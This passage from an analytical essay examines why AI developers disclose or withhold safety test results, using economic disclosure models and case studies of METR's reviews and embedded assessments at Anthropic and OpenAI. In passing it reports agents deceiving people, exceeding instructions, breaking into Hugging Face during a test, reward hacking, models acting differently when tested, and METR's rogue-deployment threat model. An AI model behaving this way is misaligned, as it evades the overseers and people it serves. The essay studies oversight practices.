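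x* − c = q(x* − k) + (1 − q)x*/2

Collecting the terms in x* on the left gives

(1 − q)x*/2 = c − qk

and therefore

x* = 2(c − qk)/(1 − q)

Every developer publishes once the expected embarrassment, qk, is at least c. In the table, c is 0.1 and q is 0.5 in every row except the first.

| Embarrassment k | Disclosure threshold | Results the developer publishes | Results only the investigator publishes | Results that stay hidden |
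|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigator | 0.2 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If being caught causes the developer no embarrassment, the investigator's presence doubles the developer's threshold for publishing. The developer has a fair chance of seeing its result published by someone else without harm to itself, so it leaves publishing to the investigator. The same proportion of results stays hidden as before, although the public now sees some of the worst ones. The developer itself becomes more open only if k is greater than c, meaning that being caught hurts it more than publishing would have.

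Whether this is likely depends on what the developer loses by publishing. A developer whose result is discovered avoids the staff time and legal review that publication requires, but competitors can still learn its methods and regulators can still react to the score. Ebert and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model, in which leaked information harms a company just as published information does. If the whole loss of 0.1 from publishing is of this kind, a discovered developer suffers it anyway, plus any embarrassment. An embarrassment of 0.1 then brings the total loss from discovery to 0.2, and developers publish every result.

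The formula assumes outsiders know that the developer already had the result. Often they can't be sure, and the developer can say the investigator's finding was new to it. Frenkel and colleagues study this case by letting the penalty grow with outsiders' belief that a company's manager knew the result. The penalty always leads to more disclosure than there would be without it, but never to full disclosure, however large it is. As companies become more open, those that stay silent are more likely to have had nothing to publish, so outsiders have less reason to blame a silent company when an analyst finds something. The companies with the very worst results therefore always do better by staying silent.

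Suppose, in the illustration, that the developer has a result with probability 0.75 and the investigator finds half of all results, whether or not the developer has them. Let the penalty be K times the probability that the developer knew. With K = 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.33 to about 0.25. Even with K = 1, which equals the gap between the worst and best possible scores, developers still withhold the lowest 12% of scores. In that case, outsiders who see the investigator's result think there is only a 26% chance that the developer already had it.

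An investigator can therefore greatly increase the penalty for concealment by establishing what the developer knew and when. A dated internal document would show this, and an evaluator with access to the developer's files is far more likely to find one than an evaluator testing the model from outside. This access can strengthen the penalty when discovery would harm the developer, although it crowds out disclosure when discovery would be harmless.

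Penalties of this kind also give developers a reason not to run tests. On average over all possible scores, outsiders value a developer that has run the test at 1/2, the same as one that everyone knows has not. But the developer that ran it also loses something when it publishes or is caught. In the example with c = 0.1, these losses average 0.08 without an investigator and 0.10 with an investigator and an embarrassment of 0.2. The difference is small, and a developer may need the results for its own engineering. But if a test is useful mainly to outsiders, the difference could be enough to persuade a developer not to run it, especially if the test is expensive.

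### Publishing sooner or later

Reports can also affect when a result comes out. In Ebert and colleagues' model, the manager can respond after a leak. Once outsiders know that a company is hiding a result, the unraveling argument applies, and every company in that position discloses. A report that only mentions an unpublished result can therefore lead the developer to release it, if publishing costs little and readers pay attention.

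Their example from business is Apple's iPhone 12. In early 2020, leaks indicated production was running late. Apple made no official statement, people speculated about a delay of several months, and the share price fell considerably. In July, the company's chief financial officer announced that the delay would be a few weeks. This was shorter than outsiders had assumed, so Apple gained by disclosing it.

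But the chance to respond later weakens the incentive to publish early. A manager who cares only about the company's short-term share price has reason to publish early to avoid the first reaction to a leak, while one who cares only about the long term can wait and see whether a leak happens. In the illustration with p = 0.75 and a 50% chance of exposure, the threshold is 0.26 for a developer that cares only about the short term, 0.31 for one that weighs both equally, and 0.39 for one that cares only about the long term. Even in the last case, only about 19% of results stay hidden for good, because every developer that a report exposes then publishes.

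A developer about to launch a model or raise money probably worries more than usual about the immediate reaction. If so, expecting a report during that period would give it more reason to publish early than expecting one several months later. Ebert and colleagues also show a reason for delay unrelated to bad news. If old information is less useful to competitors, some companies wait until it has lost its commercial value and then publish voluntarily.

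Advance notice involves a similar trade-off. Frenkel and colleagues point out that a manager who knows an analyst is about to report can disclose first and avoid the penalty for hiding the information. An evaluator that sends a developer a draft gives the developer the same opportunity. The result still becomes public, possibly in more detail than the evaluator could have given. But if developers can count on a warning, they risk little by withholding results that no evaluator has found yet.

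*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) examines how outside news affects a company that may be withholding information. Bad news about the market can lead companies to release their own information immediately, while good news can slow them down. Bad news lowers what investors will pay for a silent company, so disclosing a poor result may now be better than silence, even if it was worse the day before. This happens to many companies at once, which is why their bad announcements tend to cluster.

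For AI developers, the outside news might be an evaluator's report on a rival's model. Suppose the report leads outsiders to expect a score of 0.4 rather than 0.5 from a developer that has not run the test, but does not change the scores developers already hold. With p = 0.75, the threshold for publishing falls from 0.33 to 0.28, and developers withholding scores between these two figures publish them at once. A poor report on the industry's worst performer could therefore make other developers more open, while a favourable report on a rival would have the opposite effect.

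Activist short sellers, who bet that a company's share price will fall and then publish reports about its problems, provide one measure of how often companies respond to critical reports with new information. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) cites research by Brendel and Ryans in which 31% of the targeted companies responded to the reports. The paper also says that 12% responded with additional disclosure, but it describes this figure once as a share of all the targeted companies and once as a share of those that responded. The true rate would therefore be either 12% or about 4% of all targets.

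The rate is low on either reading, given that these companies' shareholders were watching the share price fall. Gao and Lu mention several reasons for not answering, including the time it takes to collect evidence, legal liability and the risk of revealing business secrets. All of them apply to AI developers too. Companies can also easily dismiss what short sellers write because short sellers profit when the price falls. A nonprofit evaluator's report is harder to dismiss on those grounds, but it is also unlikely to do the same immediate financial damage.

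### When scrutiny makes developers quieter

An investigator who runs independent tests instead of looking for the developer's own results can also reduce how much the developer discloses. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models several parties with separate evidence about the same question. If disclosure costs nothing, a second party has no effect on how much the first discloses. The second party makes the first disclose less if disclosing is costly, and more if hiding information is the more costly choice.

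A developer whose result is right at the threshold expects an independent test to move outsiders' opinion of it towards the truth, which affects whether it stays silent. If publishing costs 1/6 and everyone knows the result exists, this developer has a score of 1/3, but outsiders value it at 1/6 when it is silent. It therefore expects the test to raise their opinion and undo some of the damage from silence, without having to publish. Under a penalty for concealment, the developer at the threshold is worse than outsiders think, so it expects the same test to count against it. Better tests strengthen both effects.

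This agrees with the calculation for embarrassment, in which the investigator made the developer more open only when being caught was worse for the developer than publishing. It also qualifies a result from Frenkel and colleagues, who proved that outside information always leaves the public better informed when it comes from an analyst who publishes everything and companies can disclose for free. Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosure is costly and the second source also chooses what to reveal, the audience can be worse off with two sources than with one, even if the two have opposite interests. An evaluator that publishes selectively, or lets developers select what it publishes, may not bring the same benefits as that analyst.

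Strong developers may also fall silent. Quigley and Walther's 2024 paper *Inside and Outside Information* studies a regulator that designs a test, such as a stress test for banks, while the company being tested can also disclose what it knows at a cost. A strong company that expects outside information to show its strength has little reason to disclose. Once strong companies are silent, silence is no longer a sign of weakness, so weaker companies can stay silent without being identified as weak. In AI, the developers with the best safety results might rely on a respected evaluator to show how well they did, which would remove the comparison that put pressure on other developers to disclose.

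If a developer stopped publishing its own test results because an outside report had given it a good rating, readers would lose details that the evaluator could not replace. The developer can test unreleased versions of a model and versions without safeguards, and it usually has far more time than the evaluator does.

Punishing misleading disclosure can also backfire. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash*, a 2011 paper on environmental reporting, is unusually close to the AI case because the investigator is a non-governmental organisation. The organisation may audit a company and punish it for publishing its environmental successes while leaving out its failures. Under some conditions, this threat makes the company less forthcoming, because it can avoid punishment by disclosing either everything or nothing.

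Suppose a developer has one good result and one bad one. Outsiders value the developer at 0.7 if it publishes only the good result, 0.5 if it publishes nothing and 0.4 if it publishes both. With no investigator, it publishes only the good result. If an investigator imposes an expected penalty of 0.35 for selective publication, publishing only the good result is worth 0.35 to the developer, so it does best to publish nothing, and the public no longer sees even the good result. If outsiders had valued a silent developer at 0.3, the same penalty would have led it to publish both.

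Criticizing incomplete system cards risks rewarding developers for publishing less. A developer that publishes thirty scores gives an investigator many more gaps and inconsistencies to find than one that publishes three. To avoid this, the investigator also has to criticize developers for withholding results, which it can do by identifying tests that they ran and left out.

Clearer explanations of published results can discourage disclosure for a different reason. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model of misunderstood disclosures, a company that may or may not have information discloses more when readers understand its disclosures less well. If an evaluator explains exactly what a borderline score means, readers stop confusing it with a better one, and the developer may leave such a score out of its next system card. Readers could still be better off, because they would understand the remaining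 scores better.

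## On what terms do developers let investigators in?

Unlike the outside analysts in most of the models above, AI evaluators often can't publish whatever they find, because much of the best evidence is inside the company and the developer sets conditions for showing it.

### What each side wants

Anyone with an account can test a released model. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased one, read records of what AI agents have done inside the company, or question its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release can't replace this access. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested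 and behave differently. Apollo evaluates models, so it would benefit from wider access, but the break-in at Hugging Face supports its argument because the agents responsible were taking part in an internal test.

A developer gains credibility from an outsider's assessment but wants to limit what the outsider publishes. It wants to protect trade secrets, withhold information that would help attackers, and reduce its legal risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes, for example, that a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that never lets an evaluator in has no such report to hand over, so the paper warns that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to risks that others avoid.

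Developers can ask for a veto, which lets them stop a report from being published, or for a right of redaction, which only lets them remove parts of it. Readers can make some allowance for redactions if the evaluator is allowed to tell them that something is missing.

Evaluators also have information to protect. If they test a model through the developer's servers, the developer can see their questions and could train later models to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the evaluator AVERI tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google never saw. Hardware checks and agreed redactions to the code kept each side's material hidden from the other, although AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process. Methods like this may make access easier to negotiate, but the two sides still have to agree on what the evaluator can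 publish.

### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report in May. The process had four stages:

1. **Information gathering.** Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The developers also filled in a detailed questionnaire and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.
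2. **Private reports.** METR wrote a separate report for each developer.
3. **Approval of facts.** Each developer decided which non-public information about itself METR could publish.
4. **Public report.** METR combined the approved information with public evidence and its own tests in one report on the whole industry.

The developers had the most control at the third stage. They could remove any non-public information about themselves or have METR present it anonymously. Until a developer had approved some information for publication, it could also make a "silent exit", leaving the pilot without METR telling the public that it had taken part.

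Developers had much less control at the fourth stage, and none could veto the report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date as a courtesy, not for their approval. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

Because developers had no veto, METR was free to draw its own conclusions and to include public evidence that a developer might have preferred to leave out. But this freedom was limited, because each developer had already chosen which of its secrets METR could use.

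The report opens with a redaction statement, the evaluator's public note on whether removed material mattered to its conclusions. METR wrote that, except where noted in the report, the developers had removed nothing important to those conclusions. The conclusions concerned the risk of rogue deployments, so the statement could be true even if a developer had removed an unrelated, embarrassing fact that might interest its customers. METR acknowledged that it had decided subjectively which redactions to mention, and that it had not flagged the loss of some interesting supporting details.

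Anonymity also weakens the pressure on developers by spreading suspicion among them. If a report describes a serious failure at one of four companies, and readers can't tell which, each company bears only a quarter of the suspicion. If the other three all denied that it was them, that would identify the fourth, but they would have to be willing to draw attention to the subject, and readers would have to believe them.

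METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for them to take part, but it removed some of the competitive pressure that might have led the better performers to publish more.

### What METR left out

METR admitted that its need for good working relationships with developers affected the pilot, including its decision to offer silent exit. METR also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

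Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary good practice. The relationships would be a problem if METR had held flattering claims to a lower standard, and readers can't check whether it did. METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what developers must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

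### What the public learned

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes some of the evidence that came from the developers. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Such training could produce reassuring text that does not reflect what a model is really doing. METR also relied on information about the models' architecture to conclude that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Developers usually keep architecture secret, so this example shows how an investigator can publish a safety conclusion based on the architecture without revealing it.

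The companies also privately told METR about incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. METR included these in a public chart, along with incidents from system cards and cases of cheating in its own tests. Because the chart combines all three, its total doesn't show how many incidents the pilot revealed.

Some information came from individual staff. An Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training environments was the company's main defence against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

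The report also gave new details of an exercise in which a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how it monitors its AI agents. An Anthropic employee had started the collaboration separately from the pilot. The researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours, although it had no legal duty to do so.

Most of these new facts concern how developers train and supervise their models, rather than their scores on their own tests for dangerous capabilities. In some cases, the public has only a company's statement, passed on by METR. But METR thought the access was good enough to drop caveats that its earlier projects had needed. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

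### The price of silent exit

Four developers appear in METR's report, but readers can't tell why any other developer is missing. METR may never have asked it, or it may have declined to take part or withdrawn after reading its private report. The same uncertainty lets a developer conceal a bad test result, because readers can't distinguish it from a developer that never ran the test.

The earlier illustration shows how silent exit affects both what the public learns and who takes part. Suppose 75% of developers begin an assessment, which gives each one a safety score equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. No developer knows its score in advance. With silent exit, the developers that score below 1/3 leave. Outsiders value every missing developer at 1/3, and half of the missing developers began the assessment and then left.

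A developer that begins an assessment has a 1/3 chance of scoring below the threshold, in which case it leaves and outsiders value it at 1/3. Otherwise it stays, with an average score of 2/3. It can therefore expect

1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9

Now suppose the evaluator announces which developers began and which of them left. Unraveling then leads every participant to stay, including those with the worst scores. Participants can expect outsiders to value them at 1/2 on average. Outsiders also assign a value of 1/2 to developers that never began, because they know these developers have no findings to hide.

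| Rule | Expected value of beginning | Expected value of staying out | Gain from beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exit | 5/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Public exit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Even a small burden on staff time would keep a developer out if exit were public, whereas the burden would have to exceed 2/9 if exit were silent. Part of what a developer gains under silent exit is lost by developers that never began, because outsiders suspect them of having left.

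If public exit would deter every developer, silent exit is clearly better, because the public learns two-thirds of the participants' scores instead of none. If the developers would have taken part anyway, silent exit only hides the worst third of the scores. METR's pilot can't show which case is closer to the truth, because METR offered silent exit to every participant.

The illustration probably makes silent exit look better than it is. It assumes that outsiders notice which developers are missing and think worse of them, but many readers of a report on four companies won't wonder about a fifth. If readers don't notice, developers have more reason to leave or never join. A developer that already expects a bad score also has little reason to join under either rule.

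*Embedded Assessments* describes a compromise in which the developer could block publication of the findings, but the evaluator would still publish the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers would then at least know that the findings existed.

### Earlier agreements

METR's first evaluations for developers were informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits for these pilots, but that METR wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access. Before METR became a separate organisation, its team was part of the Alignment Research Center, which tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The center said it could not reliably judge the released model's risks without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (further training).

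Some later agreements required METR to submit its reports to the developer for review and approval. For example, Anthropic could veto METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. Even if a developer never refuses approval, an evaluator that expects a refusal may soften a finding before submitting the report.

The terms have not improved steadily. After the Frontier Risk Report, METR and Redwood accepted tighter restrictions for their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system. They agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI's terms for the review after the Hugging Face incident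 also gave it broad redaction rights.

OpenAI also had the evaluators accompanied on site and kept their devices on its premises. A developer that grants deeper access may demand tighter control over publication, because the evaluators see more of what it wants to protect. If so, an evaluator that negotiates only for access could end up telling the public less, even though it has learned more.

### Options for embedded assessments

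In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. METR did the first one at a frontier developer, spending three weeks at Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments*, a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and elsewhere, sets out how such arrangements could work.

An evaluator could publish nothing, only a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. A summary would give the main findings, the access the evaluator received, the limitations and the recommendations. A detailed report would add the evidence and reasoning. Developers may find a summary easier to accept, but they and the evaluator may still disagree about what belongs in it. For example, a developer might want to omit a near miss because nobody was harmed, even if it revealed an important weakness.

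The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct errors and redact sensitive information, but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would have editorial control and would state whether any redactions affected its conclusions. The developer would also publish a response saying which recommendations it planned to adopt and when, and why it rejected any others. The evaluator's report would thus lead directly to more disclosure from the developer.

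The timing of assessments also affects what the public learns. If a developer can decide each time whether to invite an evaluator, it may invite one mainly when it expects good results. The paper recommends continuous assessments partly because systems inside the company change quickly, but such assessments would also make it harder for developers to choose favorable times.

For serious findings, the paper considers several people or bodies that an evaluator could turn to:

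| Who hears about a serious problem | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the staff who normally receive findings | Easy to arrange | Senior managers may never hear about it |
| A senior employee responsible for safety | One person has to oversee the response | That person may play down the problem or lack authority |
| The board or another oversight body | It may be able to overrule management | It may not be independent enough |
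| A government body | It may have legal powers to investigate | Developers may refuse to take part |

The authors recommend that evaluators report problems to a senior employee first, then to the board or another oversight body if necessary. They want evaluators to be able to take the most serious unresolved problems to government eventually, but acknowledge that this may be difficult to arrange while participation is voluntary. None of these routes guarantees that results will become public, since a board could order a repair and never mention it outside the company.

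### What developers promised and what they agreed to

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access. According to *Embedded Assessments*, he promised them desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal, so it matters who decides what counts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also committed to employee-like access.

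The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, endorsed the idea and set minimum conditions. Evaluators should have full editorial control and should disclose and manage conflicts of interest. They should not have significant commercial ties to the developer or accept payments that depend on what they find.

In the difficult negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The companies worried that trade secrets would leak, but some of that information could be relevant to a model's risks. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

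On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Readers would then learn that Anthropic was withholding something METR thought they should know.

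The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The last limit could matter, because METR relied on architectural information in the Frontier Risk Report. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, if they are important enough to the assessment.

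Clubic also reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it may rule out a safeguard that *Embedded Assessments* proposes, in which colleagues based outside the developer regularly review the embedded evaluators' findings in case the evaluators become too close to its staff.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

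- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- The third tier adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has first-tier access, according to NDTV. It is checking what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report.

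OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results), and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. It says Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

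Six Apollo Research staff will work at OpenAI for four months, so their project will not finish until 2027. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This right would be valuable even if OpenAI removed a result, because readers could learn which parts of the company Apollo had been unable to examine.

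Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI's description supports this reading, as the company offers evaluators some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. By contrast, the METR team at Anthropic has broad access with a few exceptions.

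Mowshowitz also says nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. ITPro puts more emphasis on political pressure, including a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI the same week. OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. No law required these assessments, so they were voluntary in the sense used here, but OpenAI might not have agreed to them without the political pressure.

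The table compares METR's terms in four arrangements from 2026.

| Arrangement | Could the developer stop publication? | What could it remove? | Could METR tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's risk report | Yes | It removed nothing | The issue did not arise |
| Frontier Risk Report | No, but it could leave before approving any facts | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, and METR noted those it thought highly relevant |
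| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | METR agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | No | Information in narrow, agreed categories | Yes, and it can publicly object |

Developers' general safety policies don't guarantee any of these terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria and found that none included a commitment not to suppress outside evaluators' findings. The study estimated that a company could score 54%, triple the median of 18%, by adopting its peers' best practices, but those practices did not include this commitment.

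The policies are also vague about whether outside evaluation will happen. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The study of the 12 policies examined written commitments, so it doesn't show that any developer suppressed a finding. It examined them in 2025, before Anthropic's agreement with METR. But if a term appears only in an agreement with one evaluator, the developer can offer the next evaluator worse terms.

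### Payment and dependence

An evaluator that depends on a developer may have its own reasons to reveal little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier that inspects products for a fee and decides in advance how much to tell buyers. He showed that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing almost nothing, for example only that a product meets a minimum standard.

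Suppose developers' safety scores are again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a certifier tells the public only which developers it has inspected. If outsiders expect every developer to get a certificate, they may assume the worst about one that doesn't and value it at 0. They would value a certified developer at the average, 1/2. Even the worst developer would therefore pay up to 1/2 for a certificate, and the certifier could charge every developer that amount.

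If the certifier publishes the scores instead, its fee works like the cost of publishing in the earlier example. At a fee of f, only developers that score above 2f pay, so the certifier earns f × (1 − 2f) per developer. This peaks at 1/8, when the fee is 1/4. The certifier can earn four times as much by hiding the scores, but outsiders then learn nothing from the certificate about which developers are safer.

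METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI do give it access to their models and tokens (credit for using the models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing these would be inconvenient. METR could probably buy many of the tokens, but it can't buy access to unreleased models or internal records.

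Access can therefore have an effect similar to Lizzeri's fee. An evaluator that wants as many developers as possible to take part has a reason to promise to limit what it reveals, because developers with bad results might otherwise stay out. METR's decisions to offer silent exit and avoid comparisons fit this pattern. But METR also published unfavourable conclusions and disclosed the compromises it had made, which Lizzeri's certifier would have no reason to do.

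*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that evaluation organisations claim to be independent of AI companies but are not. METR's admissions support part of this criticism, since they show that working relationships influenced its decisions. They don't show that its main conclusions were wrong, and METR refuses payment, which removes one of the most obvious reasons for bias.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Sellers with good products prefer a certifier that reveals their quality, which makes other sellers look worse. AI developers don't currently seem to gain enough from appearing safer than their rivals for this to happen. If evaluators compete, a developer that mainly wants to avoid embarrassment could choose the one with the most lenient terms. NDTV reports that experts are concerned about independence because Anthropic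 and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

Anthropic's tiers may create a similar incentive. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Even if Anthropic never asks for a favourable report, an evaluator in this position might worry that a harsh one would harm its chances of getting either. SecureBio does have published principles for its assessments, which it says expand on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

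An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, so *Embedded Assessments* suggests a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from banks they supervised. The paper also suggests rotating evaluators between assessments, although each new team would have to learn how the developer's systems work. Few people have the necessary expertise, so excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier developer would be impractical, and the paper puts more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

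## What have inside reviews got developers to publish?

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown METR unpublished material several times. In four cases, enough is on record to compare what METR asked for with what the public learned. Drafts, dates and the developer's habits in other cases give some idea of what it would have published without a review, though nobody can observe this directly.

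### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. OpenAI can't withdraw such a model or stop people from training away its refusals, so before the release it trained versions of the model, as an attacker might, to comply with dangerous requests and to perform well on biological and cybersecurity tasks. It concluded that these versions did not reach "High" capability, a danger threshold in its safety policy.

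OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and another outside expert, Daniel Kang, to review this method. According to METR, the reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of an older OpenAI model trained in the same way. They could also question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI wanted recommendations that would improve its tests, matter for catastrophic risk and take no more than 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise.

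METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| Kind of recommendation | Number made | Number carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show its full capability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

METR says that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR itself counts eight, plus one that it considered partly addressed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives no separate figure for METR, but says that OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from all reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. These figures are inconsistent with METR's. If METR made 17 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five, yet six of the urgent ones did not come from METR. OpenAI and METR must have counted or labelled some recommendations differently.

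OpenAI mostly accepted recommendations that changed how it ran or reported tests it was already doing. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a misleading score on that test could decide whether OpenAI classed a model as High.

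In response, OpenAI trained the model on material closer to ProtocolQA and added a similar test based on procedures that are not available online. No model reached the new test's threshold of 36.4%, a score that only the best fifth of the human experts had exceeded. OpenAI also separated refusals from wrong answers. Without this breakdown, a model with dangerous knowledge could appear to lack it because it refused to answer.

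Much of what the review added to the public record was therefore new. OpenAI had not yet run the additional test, so it had no score to withhold. METR also found that OpenAI had sometimes done less than the model card suggests. For example, the card says OpenAI added graphs of how scores rise with more attempts for both biology and cybersecurity tests, but METR found such a graph for only one test in the published paper.

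The model card explains why OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had already tried this on some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information.
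- They proposed measuring how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said its closed models rarely refused the harmless questions it used as stand-ins, so the comparison would reveal little.

METR considered all six of its own urgent recommendations at least partly addressed, so these three probably came from the other reviewers. OpenAI told METR why it had not adopted METR's remaining recommendations, but the model card doesn't give those reasons, so readers can't judge why OpenAI ran only two of the six additional tests METR proposed. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers included safeguards but the final version did not, which may be why OpenAI didn't adopt the one recommendation on safeguards.

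OpenAI improved its tests more readily than it shared information. METR's most urgent request for information was for clear criteria for classing a model as High, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical capability in advance. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them or the procedure it had followed.

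By persisting, METR therefore established that the thresholds existed, but it did not get OpenAI to publish them. The model card describes a few expert scores as indicative, without explaining how OpenAI combines them into a decision. It still lists the request for clearer criteria as implemented, while METR lists it as partly addressed. This may be why OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as implemented and METR counts eight.

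METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI asked for one substantial cut. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to the question about thresholds. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison and told readers about the cut.

OpenAI would almost certainly have published the paper and the model card anyway. It had already drafted the paper and had long argued that developers should test open models this way. The review had more influence on the additional test and the figures on refusals, both of which OpenAI credits to the reviewers. It also seems unlikely that OpenAI would have published a list of objections to its method, with replies, if nobody outside the company had raised any.

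### Conclusions that depend on a developer's word

METR got information differently in its evaluations of GPT-5 and a later OpenAI coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It gave OpenAI an assurance checklist, which lists the factual statements that the evaluator's conclusions depend on and asks the developer to confirm them.

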